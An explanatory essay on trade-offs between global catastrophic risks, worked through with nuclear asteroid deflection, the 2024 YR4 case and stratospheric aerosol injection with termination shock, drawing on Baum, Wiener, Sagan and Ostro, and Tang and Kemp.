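# When preventing one global catastrophe raises the risk of another

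## What it means to trade one catastrophic risk for another

A measure that protects the world from one catastrophe can make a different catastrophe more likely. Nuclear power is a familiar example. Reactors emit very little carbon dioxide, so building more of them lowers the risk of catastrophic climate change. But a country that can run reactors and make their fuel is also closer to being able to build a bomb, so the same programme can raise the risk from nuclear weapons. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Global Catastrophes*, count this among the "deep dilemmas" of their field. Similar dilemmas arise with asteroids, climate engineering, virus research and the control of artificial intelligence.

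Analysts call such a choice a risk-risk trade-off, in which an action lowers one risk but raises another. The target risk is the one the decision-maker wants to reduce, here climate change. The countervailing risk is the one the action creates or increases, here nuclear war.

### Global and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophe is an event that does severe damage to human civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity recovers. Writers disagree about how severe the damage has to be. Baum and Barrett (2018), in *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, collect several proposals. In 1999, Atkinson required the death of at least a quarter of humanity, about two billion people today. Bostrom and Ćirković in 2008 set a much lower minimum, between 10,000 and 10 million deaths, or between $1 billion and $1 trillion in damage. Baum and Handoh in 2014 instead asked whether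 an event exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state.

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a definition along these lines in 2002, though some later writers use "existential" only for extinction. A war that killed two billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never rebuilt.

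The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the gap between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is much larger than the gap between killing nobody and killing 99%. On his view, it would be worth accepting a somewhat higher risk of a terrible war in return for a lower risk of extinction. Baum and Barrett object that Parfit assumed the surviving 1% would recover. If the survivors stayed few and poor until the Earth became uninhabitable, in roughly a billion years, the loss could come close to that of extinction. Their objection means that judging such a trade requires first asking what would happen to the survivors.

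### Four types of trade-off

*Risk vs. Risk* (Graham and Wiener, 1995), a book about more ordinary hazards such as pesticides, drinking water and car design, provides the standard scheme for sorting these choices. It divides countervailing risks into four types, based on whether they are the same kind of harm as the target risk and whether they fall on the same people. *What's the Risk in Risk?* (Esty, 1996), a review of the book, lays out the four types.

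| | Falls on the same people | Falls on different people |
|---|---|---|
| **Same kind of harm** | Risk offset | Risk transfer |
| **Different kind of harm** | Risk substitution | Risk transformation |

In an offset, the remedy brings back some of the danger it removes. Fuel-economy rules save petrol, but they also make driving cheaper, so people drive more and use up some of the fuel saved. Wiener gives a larger-scale example in his 2005 review of *Catastrophe*, a book by the American judge Richard Posner. An attempt to deflect an asteroid could splinter it into many smaller pieces that are even more likely to hit the Earth.

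Substitution replaces one harm with another for the same people. A city that puts less chlorine in its water lowers its residents' risk of cancer but raises their risk of infection. A chapter in *Risk vs. Risk* concludes that the extra infections would probably outweigh the reduction in cancer. Nuclear power is another example, since it could lower the risk of runaway warming but raise the risk of nuclear war, both of which threaten almost everyone.

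Car airbags are a case of transfer. According to an official American count from 1997, cited by Wiener (1998) in *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Marine cloud brightening could transfer a catastrophic risk. Ships would spray sea salt into the air so that clouds reflect more sunlight, and a country might use this to cool its own region. Wiener, Felgenhauer and Borsuk (2025) warn in *Multi-Risk Governance of Solar Radiation Modification* that this could change rainfall in neighbouring countries. If the rains failed across a large farming region, the neighbours would suffer the kind of climate disaster that the first country had escaped.

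In a transformation, both the harm and the victims change. A ban on the pesticide DDT protects wildlife but can expose people to malaria. Similarly, a state that uses nuclear weapons to destroy an enemy's arsenal may lower the risk of an attack on its own cities, but smoke from a nuclear war could block sunlight and ruin harvests. Baum (2014) writes in *The Great Downside Dilemma for Risky Emerging Technologies* that the resulting famine could threaten millions or even billions of people. Many of them would live in countries that had no part in the conflict.

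The distinction between the same people and different people is less useful for extinction risks. Extinction kills everybody, so a trade between two extinction risks is always an offset or a substitution, at least among people now alive. It can still be a transfer between generations if people today make themselves safer by leaving a danger for later.

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008), in *The Precautionary Principle and Risk-Risk Tradeoffs*, reviewed numerous alleged trade-offs from the literature on health and the environment and found that only a small number were real. Wiener himself warned in 1998 that some claims were exaggerated, citing the danger to workers who clean up toxic waste. Those workers would otherwise be doing another job with its own hazards, so the cleanup adds only the difference in risk between the two jobs. The same correction applies to catastrophes, since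 a war that was likely anyway cannot be attributed entirely to the measure that preceded it.

### Risk-superior options

Graham and Wiener thought decision-makers should look for a risk-superior option rather than simply pick the lesser evil. Such an option lowers the target risk without raising the countervailing one, or lowers both.

Wiener explains the idea with a graph from economics. One axis shows protection against the target risk and the other shows protection against the countervailing risk. With its present technology and resources, a society can reach any point on or below a curve, and along the curve, more protection against one risk means less against the other. Weakening car airbags moves society along the curve, because fewer children die but more adults do. A "smart" airbag that adjusts to the occupant's size pushes the whole curve outwards, so fewer children and fewer adults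 die. Sometimes the better option needs no invention. Wiener (2020), in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World*, notes that part of the answer to the airbag problem was to make children ride in the back.

It is harder to be sure that an option is risk-superior when the risks are catastrophic and nobody has seen them happen. Nuclear fusion, for example, might one day supply energy without fossil fuels. Baum lists it among the technologies that could bring major benefits without a significant risk of catastrophe, but in 2005 Wiener had used it as an example of an energy source that might carry a very small risk of catastrophe. Baum's judgement seems more reasonable, but it is still a judgement about a technology that has not yet been used at scale.

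### Why people miss the second risk

Part of the explanation is how governments divide up their work. An environmental agency is responsible for keeping fumes out of the air the public breathes. If a factory complies by keeping more of the fumes indoors, its workers may suffer, but another agency is responsible for their safety. Wiener (2014), in *Learning from Research about Risk Regulation*, compares agencies to polluting companies because both have an incentive to push harm outside their own territory. The people who bear the new risk often have no voice in the decision, which makes transfers and transformations especially easy to overlook. Governments also tend to write rules quickly after a crisis, with only that crisis in mind, which makes the problem worse.

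Experts also have narrow specialties. Someone who has spent a career on one hazard knows how to measure progress against it, but may have little idea how a proposed remedy would affect other risks. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions* makes this criticism of asteroid defence, arguing that planners concentrate on the asteroids and should also consider the risk of war.

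Graham and Wiener's advice was to "treat the whole patient", as a good doctor would. Esty found this too abstract to be useful. He put much of the blame on Congress, which writes narrow laws and splits their oversight among many committees. He preferred a proposal by Stephen Breyer, then a Supreme Court justice, for a small group of experts with authority across agencies. Graham and Wiener were warier of giving one body so much power. For risks that cross borders, there is usually no such body to empower.

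A better organisation chart would still leave a deeper difficulty. In the well-known tragedy of the commons, many people deplete something they share, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies sometimes escape, since they can watch the fish disappear and learn to cooperate. Wiener (2016), in *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, describes a different trap, in which people misperceive and mismanage rare catastrophes because they have no experience to learn from. He points to a few causes:

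- The unavailability heuristic. People judge a danger partly by how easily an example comes to mind. When there is no example, Sunstein and Zeckhauser observe in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, they slight the risk and tend not to act.
- Mass numbing. Concern does not grow in step with the number of victims, and one child in danger may move people more than a forecast of a billion deaths.
- Underdeterrence. The threat of a lawsuit or a punishment does little to restrain somebody whose mistake would ruin the courts along with everything else.

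The first atomic test, in 1945, shows how little experience people may have to guide them. Some of the physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and the decisive experiment would be the test itself. Their calculations made such a catastrophe look extremely unlikely but, as Baum recounts, they still regretted in their report "the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations".

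Some evidence goes against the claim that people neglect rare risks. Wiener's 2005 review mentions research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others in which people sometimes neglected routine dangers and exaggerated rare and dreadful ones. His later article offers a way to reconcile this research with the claim. The public tends to worry more than experts do after a vivid, memorable event, but less than experts do about catastrophes that nobody has lived through.

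Wiener thinks this inability to learn is the best argument for taking precautions early, better than uncertainty alone. But the argument applies to both sides of a trade-off. If a government should act against an improbable disaster before there is proof, it should also guard against an improbable disaster that its own action might cause. A rule that always demanded precaution could therefore forbid both acting and doing nothing, so the government has to weigh one risk against the other.

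### The basic test

The simplest way to weigh them is a net-risk test: act only if the target risk falls by more than the countervailing risk rises, with each change weighted by how severe the catastrophe would be. In symbols, the action passes if

fall in P(target) × severity of target > rise in P(countervailing) × severity of countervailing

where P is the probability of the catastrophe over some fixed period. Wiener's 2014 version tells decision-makers to make the difference between the two sides as large as possible. His fuller version also adds any side benefits and subtracts the cost of the action.

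Suppose catastrophe A has a 10% chance of happening this century and catastrophe B has a 1% chance, and that the two are equally severe and independent. A proposed action would cut the risk of A to 5% but raise the risk of B to 4%.

| | Risk of A | Risk of B | Chance of escaping both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the action | 10% | 1% | 0.90 × 0.99 = 89.1% |
| With the action | 5% | 4% | 0.95 × 0.96 = 91.2% |

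The action quadruples the risk of B but is still worth taking, because it raises the chance of getting through the century without either catastrophe by 2.1 percentage points. (Subtracting the 3-point rise from the 5-point fall gives 2 points because it double-counts the cases in which both catastrophes happen.) The action would stop helping if it raised the risk of B to about 6.2%.

An action can pass the test and still be worse than an alternative. Suppose a milder measure would cut A only to 6% but raise B only to 1.5%. The chance of escaping both would be 0.94 × 0.985, or about 92.6%. The milder measure is not risk-superior, since it too raises B, but it gives a better chance of escaping both than the stronger one. This is why Wiener insists that a countervailing risk can matter to a decision even when it is smaller than the reduction in the target risk, and may be a reason to choose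 a different way of acting.

Analysts cannot trace every side effect of every option, and delaying a decision to look for more can also do harm. Wiener's rule of thumb is to keep looking as long as the likely improvement in the decision is worth more than the time and effort of finding it. This could justify a very long search when the decision involves a catastrophe.

The arithmetic in the example makes three simplifying assumptions. It treats the probabilities as known, but most global catastrophes have no record from which to calculate them. It also treats A and B as equally bad; if B were twice as severe as A, the same figures would be a reason not to act. Baum and Barrett simplify similarly when they compare measures by how much each reduces the overall probability of global catastrophe for its cost, though they acknowledge that real catastrophes differ in severity. Finally, multiplying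 the two chances of escape is correct only if the risks are independent, but a war, for instance, can easily set off other disasters.

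## Nuclear explosives for deflecting asteroids

If astronomers found a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth, a nuclear explosion might be the only way to deflect it. But a programme that kept nuclear explosives ready for this purpose could make nuclear war more likely, for instance by giving states a reason to keep weapons they would otherwise give up. The target risk here is an asteroid impact, and the countervailing risk is nuclear war.

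Using nuclear explosives to deflect asteroids is the clearest example of a trade-off between global catastrophes, because the risk it would reduce is unusually well measured. Astronomers can count asteroids, calculate their orbits and estimate past collision rates from craters on the Earth and the Moon. In *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, the astronomers Sagan and Ostro (1994) estimated that an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres across could cause a global catastrophe. Dust would darken and cool most of the planet, farming would collapse, and more than a billion people would probably die. They estimated that such impacts happen about once every 500,000 years on average, which is a chance of about 1 in 5,000 per century. There is no comparable record for nuclear war, and Johns Hopkins APL's *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* describes both its likelihood and its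 consequences as highly uncertain.

### When a nuclear explosive would be needed

A gentler way to move an asteroid is to crash a spacecraft, called a "kinetic impactor", into it. The crash changes the asteroid's speed very slightly, but over several years that can be enough to make it miss Earth. NASA tried this in September 2022 with its Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART), when a spacecraft travelling at about 22,000 kilometres per hour hit Dimorphos, a harmless asteroid 160 metres wide that circles a larger one. The crash shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken just under 12 hours, by about 32 minutes. According to Koplow (2024), in *Planetary Defense*, the asteroid's path changed more than most earlier calculations had predicted. A small spacecraft can have this much effect partly because debris flies out of the crater and pushes the asteroid the other way. *Preliminary Analysis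 into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) assumes that debris makes the total push three times as strong as the spacecraft's alone, which is within the range that DART's scientists measured.

Koplow, a law professor, writes that a kinetic impactor could work only on an asteroid up to a few hundred metres across, and only with plenty of warning. It also needs a fairly solid target rather than a loose pile of rubble. If the asteroid were larger, or astronomers found it late, a nuclear explosive might be necessary. The leading proposal, which nobody has tested in space, is to set off the explosive a short distance from the asteroid. Radiation would vaporise a thin layer of the surface, and the asteroid would recoil as the vapour flew off.

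Too strong a push could break the asteroid and leave large pieces heading for the Earth. *Space Mission Options for Reconnaissance and Mitigation of Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Barbee, Vavrina and colleagues, 2025) uses two rules of thumb based on escape velocity, the speed a loose rock would need to leave the asteroid for good. To keep the asteroid in one piece, a mission should change the asteroid's speed by no more than a tenth of escape velocity. To destroy it safely, the mission should aim for a change of at least ten times escape velocity, so that the asteroid breaks into widely scattered fragments no more than 10 metres across. For an asteroid 60 metres wide, escape velocity is only about 3.4 centimetres per second.

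An article in Scientific American points out that the need for nuclear explosives has been shrinking, because the asteroids too big for a kinetic impactor to deflect are also the rarest and the easiest to find. According to Koplow, astronomers have found 854 near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide and suspect that dozens more exist. Nuclear explosives would now be most useful against an object discovered with little warning.

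### Baum's comparison of the two risks

In 2019 Seth Baum published the first full-length analysis of this trade-off in the journal *Risk Analysis*. He compared how much a nuclear deflection programme would reduce the risk from asteroids with how much it might increase the risk of nuclear war and other violent conflict (GCRI, *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*).

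For the asteroid risk, Baum considered the other ways of deflecting an asteroid, because a nuclear explosive adds little if a kinetic impactor could do the job. The probability of an asteroid impact is perhaps better quantified than that of any other global catastrophe, but it is much less clear how many people would die.

On the conflict side, Baum looked at how a programme would affect the prospects for nuclear disarmament and the use of nuclear weapons in violence. Koplow reports that opponents of abolishing nuclear weapons already cite asteroid defence as a reason to keep them. In a later paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, however, Baum found that the conflict with disarmament would matter only once the world had far fewer nuclear weapons than it has now. While states keep thousands of warheads for military reasons, setting a few aside for asteroids changes little. He also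 considered whether a nuclear mission could weaken the taboo against using these weapons.

Baum could not reliably quantify how keeping nuclear weapons affects the expected harm from war, and it is unclear whether keeping them raises or lowers it. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may also make one less likely because states are afraid to start it. For example, if keeping the weapons halved the chance of a major war but tripled the deaths it would cause, expected deaths would rise by half. If it halved the chance but less than doubled the deaths, expected deaths would fall.

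Baum judged that nuclear deflection would tend to increase the total risk. He had low confidence in this, and called the paper a first attempt at a complex topic.

Some rough arithmetic makes his judgement easier to assess. In a 2015 article reposted by the website TRANSCEND, Baum wrote that a large impact and a nuclear war would have similar consequences. If they are equally bad, and a nuclear programme would always stop the asteroid, the basic net-risk test gives the following limits.

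| Situation | Chance of a catastrophic impact | Rise in the chance of nuclear war that would cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No survey of the sky | 1 in 5,000 per century | 0.02 percentage points |
| Surveys have ruled out nine-tenths of the risk | 1 in 50,000 per century | 0.002 percentage points |
| A known large asteroid has a 10% chance of hitting | 10% | 10 percentage points |

Nobody can detect a change of 0.002 percentage points in the risk of nuclear war. While no dangerous asteroid is in sight, even a slight increase in that risk would make the programme a mistake, which supports Baum's tentative view. But if the programme slightly strengthened deterrence, it would be worthwhile even without an asteroid.

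In the last row, by contrast, astronomers have already found a large asteroid that will probably hit, and a nuclear mission would be worth a considerable risk of conflict. This is a reason to put off the decision until there is a real threat, but the law makes that awkward. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 forbids any nuclear explosion in space, even a peaceful one, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids placing nuclear weapons in orbit. An international group of lawyers, set up by NASA and other space agencies, prefers a solution that Koplow describes. The UN Security Council would authorise a particular mission and could limit the number and type of explosives. That would avoid a permanent exception to the treaties, though any of the Council's five permanent members could veto the mission.

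Waiting also has technical drawbacks. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) argues that the devices need a full test well before an emergency, because they would have to work reliably after possibly years in space. A political agreement might also come too late. *2019 PDC Mitigation Mission Options* (Barbee, Chodas and colleagues, 2019) presents an exercise in which kinetic impactors accidentally broke up an imaginary asteroid. Nuclear devices had stayed on the ground because of "widespread controversy that was not resolved in time". The organisers invented that story, so it is not evidence of how governments would behave, but it is a believable way for the plan to fail.

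### Steering asteroids toward the Earth

Sagan and Ostro had a different objection, often called the deflection dilemma. They argued that anyone who can push a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. In Graham and Wiener's scheme, this would be a risk offset.

Sagan and Ostro thought that aiming an asteroid at the Earth would be harder than deflecting one, but not by orders of magnitude. Of the 100 or so large asteroids known in 1994, only about one per century would pass close enough for someone to steer it into the Earth. One candidate was 1991 OA, which explosions totalling about 60 megatons could put on course to hit in 2070. But they believed that about 2,000 large asteroids existed. If astronomers found them all, an attacker could expect a suitable one roughly every five years, and could destroy civilisation by diverting it with a small number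 of nuclear weapons.

The chance of a natural catastrophe of this kind was only one in a few thousand per century, and they thought deliberate or accidental misuse of a deflection system was probably much more likely. They did not assume that people would act rationally, since in 1945 Hitler had ordered the destruction of things that Germans themselves needed to survive. They advised surveying the sky at once but building deflection systems only after finding a threat. A survey would probably give decades of warning, so waiting would add almost no risk.

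Sagan and Ostro acknowledged some safeguards: many countries would be watching an asteroid that came close, and steering it would take a series of explosions that others might notice. Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* goes further, arguing that asteroids would make poor weapons and that being able to deflect one does not mean being able to aim it.

Barbee and colleagues calculated the deflections needed for 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres wide that for a time seemed to have a small chance of hitting the Moon. To make it miss the Moon, a mission would have had to shift its path by at most about 2,600 kilometres. Making it hit the Earth instead would have required a shift of about 250,000 kilometres, nearly a hundred times as far, and a push that strong would almost certainly have broken the asteroid apart.

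An attacker could choose a more convenient asteroid, so this example does not refute Sagan and Ostro. Still, the replies are convincing about a state that wants to win a war, since it would need a large space programme and years of patience, and it already has missiles that arrive within the hour. They are less convincing about somebody who wants to kill everyone and does not mind waiting. Very few people have both that wish and the means to carry it out, and Sagan and Ostro offered no calculation to support their view that misuse was more likely than a natural impact. Their advice to wait, however, depends on having enough warning rather than on that view.

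### The case of 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered the asteroid 2024 YR4 in December 2024. It was far too small to cause a global catastrophe, but it could have devastated a city. The estimated chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032 reached about 3% on 18 February 2025, and within five days new observations had ruled out an impact. The chance that it would hit the Moon then rose to about 4%. Barbee and colleagues cite research suggesting that a collision with the Moon could raise the number of tiny meteoroids near the Earth to as much as 1,000 times the usual level for a few days, endangering astronauts and satellites.

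They concluded that deflecting the asteroid was impractical. Even at the best time for a push, November 2028, the largest push that might be needed could have broken the asteroid if its mass was at the low end of the estimates. Destroying it was more realistic. A nuclear mission to do so could have launched between late 2029 and late 2031, and a kinetic one between April 2030 and April 2032. A nuclear explosive was therefore not the only option for an asteroid of this size, even with less than eight years between discovery and possible impact.

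Astronomers had expected to lose sight of asteroid 2024 YR4 until 2028, but a team found two short periods in February 2026 when the James Webb Space Telescope might be able to see it, according to ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*. With the new images, NASA (2026) calculated that the asteroid would miss the Moon by 21,200 kilometres. The orbit had not changed, but the estimate of it had improved. Without those images, governments might have had to start building a mission, possibly a nuclear one, before they knew whether they needed it.

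Tomaswick (2026), in *Nuking An Asteroid on Short Notice Could Save Us*, reports that researchers at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology have modelled two scenarios for using nuclear explosives against an asteroid as a last resort.

### Early detection as a risk-superior option

Finding an asteroid early makes it possible to deflect it with much less force. For 2024 YR4, Barbee and colleagues calculated that a push about 50 days before the possible collision would have had to be roughly 1,400 times as strong as one in November 2028. With enough warning, a kinetic impactor can therefore deflect an asteroid that would otherwise require a nuclear explosive. Better telescopes lower the risk from asteroids without giving anyone a new reason to keep nuclear weapons.

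Astronomers could also lower the risk of nuclear war directly by alerting military commanders when they see an asteroid coming. An asteroid that explodes in the atmosphere without warning could look like an attack, and a government might retaliate against a country that had done nothing. Baum's later paper lists seven past events that could have led to such a mistake. In 2018, an object exploded over the Bering Sea with the energy of 173 kilotons of TNT, and the American military assessed it as a possible nuclear event.

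The search for smaller asteroids is far behind schedule. In 2005 the US Congress told NASA to find 90% of near-Earth objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020. NASA estimates there may be 25,000 such objects. The Secure World Foundation's *Leading on Global Planetary Defense Efforts* reports that NASA had found only about 44% of them by March 2025 and expected to need until 2050 to reach the target. A new space telescope, NEO Surveyor, should help by detecting the heat of asteroids too dark to see easily in visible light. The Washington Times (2026) reports that funding problems pushed the telescope's planned launch from 2026 to 2028, while its estimated cost rose from $1 billion to $1.6 billion. In October 2026 NASA (2026) was still preparing the spacecraft.

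Even detecting asteroids carries some risk. A complete catalogue would help an attacker choose an asteroid, and Sagan and Ostro feared that finding many threatening orbits might frighten the public into demanding unnecessary deflection systems. They still supported a survey, because a catalogue is harmless without the means to move asteroids.

Comets from the outer solar system are harder to deal with. They may account for up to a quarter of the serious impact risk, and astronomers might see one only a few months before it arrived. Sagan and Ostro thought that the world probably couldn't afford an adequate defence against them, and that building one would create risks even less acceptable than the comets themselves. They hoped that detectors far from the Sun might eventually give enough warning.

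## Cooling the planet with stratospheric aerosols

Stratospheric aerosol injection is a proposal to cool the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere. The target risk is catastrophic climate change. According to Ifri's *Solar Radiation Management*, the UN Environment Programme forecasts that warming could peak between 2.2°C and 3.6°C this century. One countervailing risk is that the spraying might suddenly stop, and much of the warming it had masked would then arrive within about a decade. Another is conflict between states over how to run it. Much of the danger comes from having to continue the spraying for decades, whereas a nuclear mission to an asteroid would be over in a few years.

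### How the cooling works

Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide or a similar gas, which turns into tiny droplets of sulphuric acid. The droplets would spread around the globe and reflect about 1% of incoming sunlight (Legal Planet, *The Politics of Geoengineering Are Getting Stranger*, 2025). Large volcanic eruptions have the same effect, and Mount Pinatubo's in 1991 cooled the world by roughly 0.5°C. Large-scale spraying could start to lower average temperatures within months (Lazard, *Planetary Power*, 2026), whereas cuts in emissions take decades to make much difference.

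Stratospheric aerosol injection would also be cheap compared with the damage from climate change. *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018) used the highest estimates then available for a very large programme, about $50 billion for equipment and $12.5 billion a year to run it. *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?* (Horton, Smith and Keith, 2025) considered a programme that would cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would need between one and ten million tonnes of sulphur a year and up to several hundred high-altitude aircraft of a kind nobody has yet built.

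The droplets would offset warming without removing the greenhouse gases that cause it, so carbon dioxide would go on making the oceans more acidic. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) notes that acidification could even speed up, because natural carbon sinks absorb more carbon dioxide on a cooler planet. The cooling would also change rainfall, so it would not simply restore the old climate. Lazard reports that climate models disagree about whether some regions would become wetter or drier.

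The droplets fall out of the stratosphere within a year or two, but carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so the aircraft would have to keep replacing the droplets. If emissions continued, they would have to spray more every year to hold the temperature steady, and the hidden warming would grow.

### Termination shock

Termination shock is the rapid warming that could follow if aerosol cooling stopped. Parker and Irvine stress that it would happen only if the cooling were large and the stop were both sudden and lasting.

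The last condition matters because two delays would slow the warming. The droplets would thin out gradually, with 92% remaining after a month and more than half after eight months. The oceans and atmosphere also take time to warm. Even if all the droplets vanished at once, only about a quarter of the eventual warming would arrive within a year and about half within a decade. SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* cites a modelling study in which a one-year interruption reduced a large programme's cooling by 20%, but the cooling recovered quickly once spraying resumed.

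If half the hidden warming returns within a decade, the severity of a lasting stop is easy to estimate. The last column of the table shows how long operators would need to phase out the cooling to limit warming to 0.2°C per decade.

| Warming hidden by aerosols | Extra warming in the decade after a sudden stop | Time for a gentle phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 20 years |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 50 years |
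| 2°C | 1°C | 100 years |
| 4°C | 2°C | 200 years |

For comparison, the rate of warming in model projections peaks at about 0.2°C per decade if the world cuts emissions very deeply, and about 0.5°C per decade if emissions are extremely high. The extra warming in the table would add to whatever warming greenhouse gases were causing at the time.

Baum and colleagues cite simulations in which temperatures rise by about 2°C per decade after aerosol injection stops, ten times the rate at the time they wrote. By this rule of thumb, warming that fast requires about 4°C of hidden warming, so the simulations describe a world that has kept emitting greenhouse gases and relied heavily on aerosols. A programme that hid less than about 0.4°C would carry little risk of termination shock, but it would also leave most of the climate problem unsolved.

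Parker and Irvine then asked what could cause a lasting stop. Terrorists would have to disable most of a fleet of several hundred aircraft spread over many airfields, although a cyberattack might conceivably ground them all at once. Even then, operators would have months to make repairs or bring in backup aircraft. The equipment is cheap enough for several countries to keep their own, and if they did, no single country could end the cooling by withdrawing. Parker and Irvine concluded that a system with backups, run by agreement among a few powerful countries, should survive "all but the most extreme catastrophes". In *Stratospheric aerosol injection research and existential risk*, Halstead (2018) also considers the risk of termination overstated.

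### Four routes to catastrophe

*A Fate Worse Than Warming?* (Tang and Kemp, 2021) focuses mainly on extreme catastrophes and describes four ways aerosol cooling could contribute to a global catastrophe.

The first is direct ecological harm. Spraying could reduce monsoon rains, and a poor choice of particles could destroy a lot of ozone. Tang and Kemp found no known effect that seemed able to cause a global catastrophe by itself, but they could not rule out an unforeseen tipping point. In a forum discussion of his paper, *Climate change, geoengineering, and existential risk*, Halstead points out that volcanoes have cooled the planet without causing a disaster, and that operators could adjust the spraying if something went wrong. Tang and Kemp reply that a long programme might have different effects from an eruption, especially if it used different particles in a climate that people had already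 altered. But Halstead also argues that the models are uncertain about extreme warming too, since nobody has tested its effects either. This is a good reason not to treat unknown side effects as decisive.

Even if it caused no catastrophe, cooling would save some people from the heat but could kill others through air pollution or changes in ultraviolet light. Legal Planet describes the harmful side effects in general as well understood and small compared with the climate damage avoided. Tang and Kemp were much less confident about the effects on health. In 2021 they found only four papers on the subject, and the few estimates of deaths from air quality and ultraviolet exposure were very uncertain.

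The second route is interaction with other hazards. After a large volcanic eruption, operators would have to cut back the spraying within weeks, and perhaps increase it in the opposite hemisphere to avoid disrupting rainfall. A solar storm as strong as the Carrington Event of 1859 could cause power failures lasting months or years and ground the aircraft. Tang and Kemp cite estimates ranging from 0.46% to 20.3% for the chance of such a storm over about a decade. A nuclear war could produce the worst combination, because smoke would cool a planet that aerosols were already cooling, and temperatures would then shoot up as both cleared.

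Third, aerosol cooling could add to systemic risk, the danger that a failure in one part of a connected system will spread to others. Even small changes in harvests can cause large swings in food prices, which can lead to violence in unstable countries. One study found that worldwide yields of maize, wheat and rice could rise, because crops would benefit from the extra carbon dioxide without suffering as much heat, but another found that groundnut yields in India might fall. Tang and Kemp judged the known effects to be modest, though researchers had barely studied how they might spread.

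They were most concerned about the fourth route, latent risk, a danger that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. While the spraying continues, the warming it masks does no harm. If another disaster stops the spraying for years, that warming arrives when people are least able to cope. Aerosol cooling can therefore make some unlikely futures much worse even as it makes the most likely ones milder.

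Tang and Kemp accuse Parker and Irvine of assuming the best case. As they describe it, Parker and Irvine argued that rich countries could afford to restart the spraying even after losing 75% of their GDP. Tang and Kemp answer that governments often fail to do things that are affordable and obviously worthwhile. An extra three billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine would have cost between $18 billion and $120 billion and brought $17.4 trillion in benefits, yet production stayed far too low. Governments would also be tempted to cut funding for backup aircraft. They would be most likely to turn to aerosols in an emergency, when there was a lot of warming to mask and little trust between countries.

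The vaccine comparison is weaker than it looks, because vaccinating the world required many governments and companies to cooperate, while a single capable country could restart the spraying. Nuclear war is a more serious obstacle to a restart, since it could disable most of the capable countries together. Horton and colleagues think only ten countries have the aerospace industry to build the fleet: the United States, France, Germany, Britain, Japan, Canada, Russia, China, India and Brazil. Six of them have nuclear weapons. A restart therefore seems likely after a recession or a moderate pandemic, and much less likely after a large nuclear war. Tang and Kemp themselves accept that latent risk is a danger only with the greatest catastrophes and the heaviest use of aerosols.

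### The double catastrophe

Baum and colleagues had analyzed such a case in 2013. In their scenario, the world uses aerosols to hold temperatures steady while emissions continue. People know that stopping would be dangerous, so they keep spraying for as long as they can. Then a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster causes society to collapse. The survivors can no longer fly the aircraft, and the warming that follows is a second catastrophe.

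Baum and colleagues describe what this might mean after a severe pandemic. The survivors live in isolated farming regions without trade, and their stocks of fuel and fertiliser run down. People have farmed by hand for most of history, so many communities could probably get by in a stable climate. But if temperatures were rising by several degrees per decade, farmers might not know which crops to plant, and might not have the right seeds. A few days of extreme heat at the wrong time can ruin a harvest. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, though they called their account crude and thought the survivors might adapt and rebuild.

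International cooperation could make an interruption of the spraying less likely but more harmful. If one country ran the programme alone, a local disaster could stop it, but the rest of the world could resume the spraying or phase it out slowly. A broad coalition would be much harder to stop. Neither world war would have been enough to stop one, even with the 1918 influenza pandemic added to the first, because the United States and other industrial countries kept their technical capacity. But a durable coalition could mask more and more warming, and anything big enough to stop it would leave almost nobody able to help.

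To decide whether aerosol cooling is worth the risk, Baum and colleagues consider only the permanent destruction of advanced civilisation, including extinction. They assume that successful cooling carries almost no risk of this, and that the spraying would almost never stop without a prior catastrophe. Cooling then lowers the overall risk if

P(climate change alone destroys civilisation) > P(another catastrophe destroys civilisation only because the cooling stops)

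The right-hand side leaves out disasters that civilisation would survive even with a termination shock, and those that would destroy it even without one. Baum and colleagues think it plausible that climate change alone would be unlikely to destroy civilisation for good. In that case, cooling could be the wrong choice under the rule even if it would very probably make life better. People would have to endure severe warming to avoid a small chance of something worse. Future leaders might find this unbearable and start spraying anyway, so Baum and colleagues raise the possibility that today's scientists should not develop the technology.

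The rule's result depends on the estimated risks from climate change and nuclear war, as a rough calculation shows. Halstead puts the existential risk from the environmental effects of climate change between less than 1% and 3.5%. Tang and Kemp cite a model that puts the annual chance of an accidental nuclear war between the United States and Russia at 0.9%. At that rate, the chance of such a war during 50 years of heavy aerosol use would be 1 − 0.991⁵⁰, or about 36%. If the climate risk is 1%, cooling does more harm than good if termination shock would cause permanent destruction in more than about 3% of those wars that would otherwise have been survivable, measured as a share of all such wars. If the climate risk is 3.5%, the threshold is about 10%. If the annual chance of war is only 0.1% and the climate risk is 1%, the threshold rises to about 20%.

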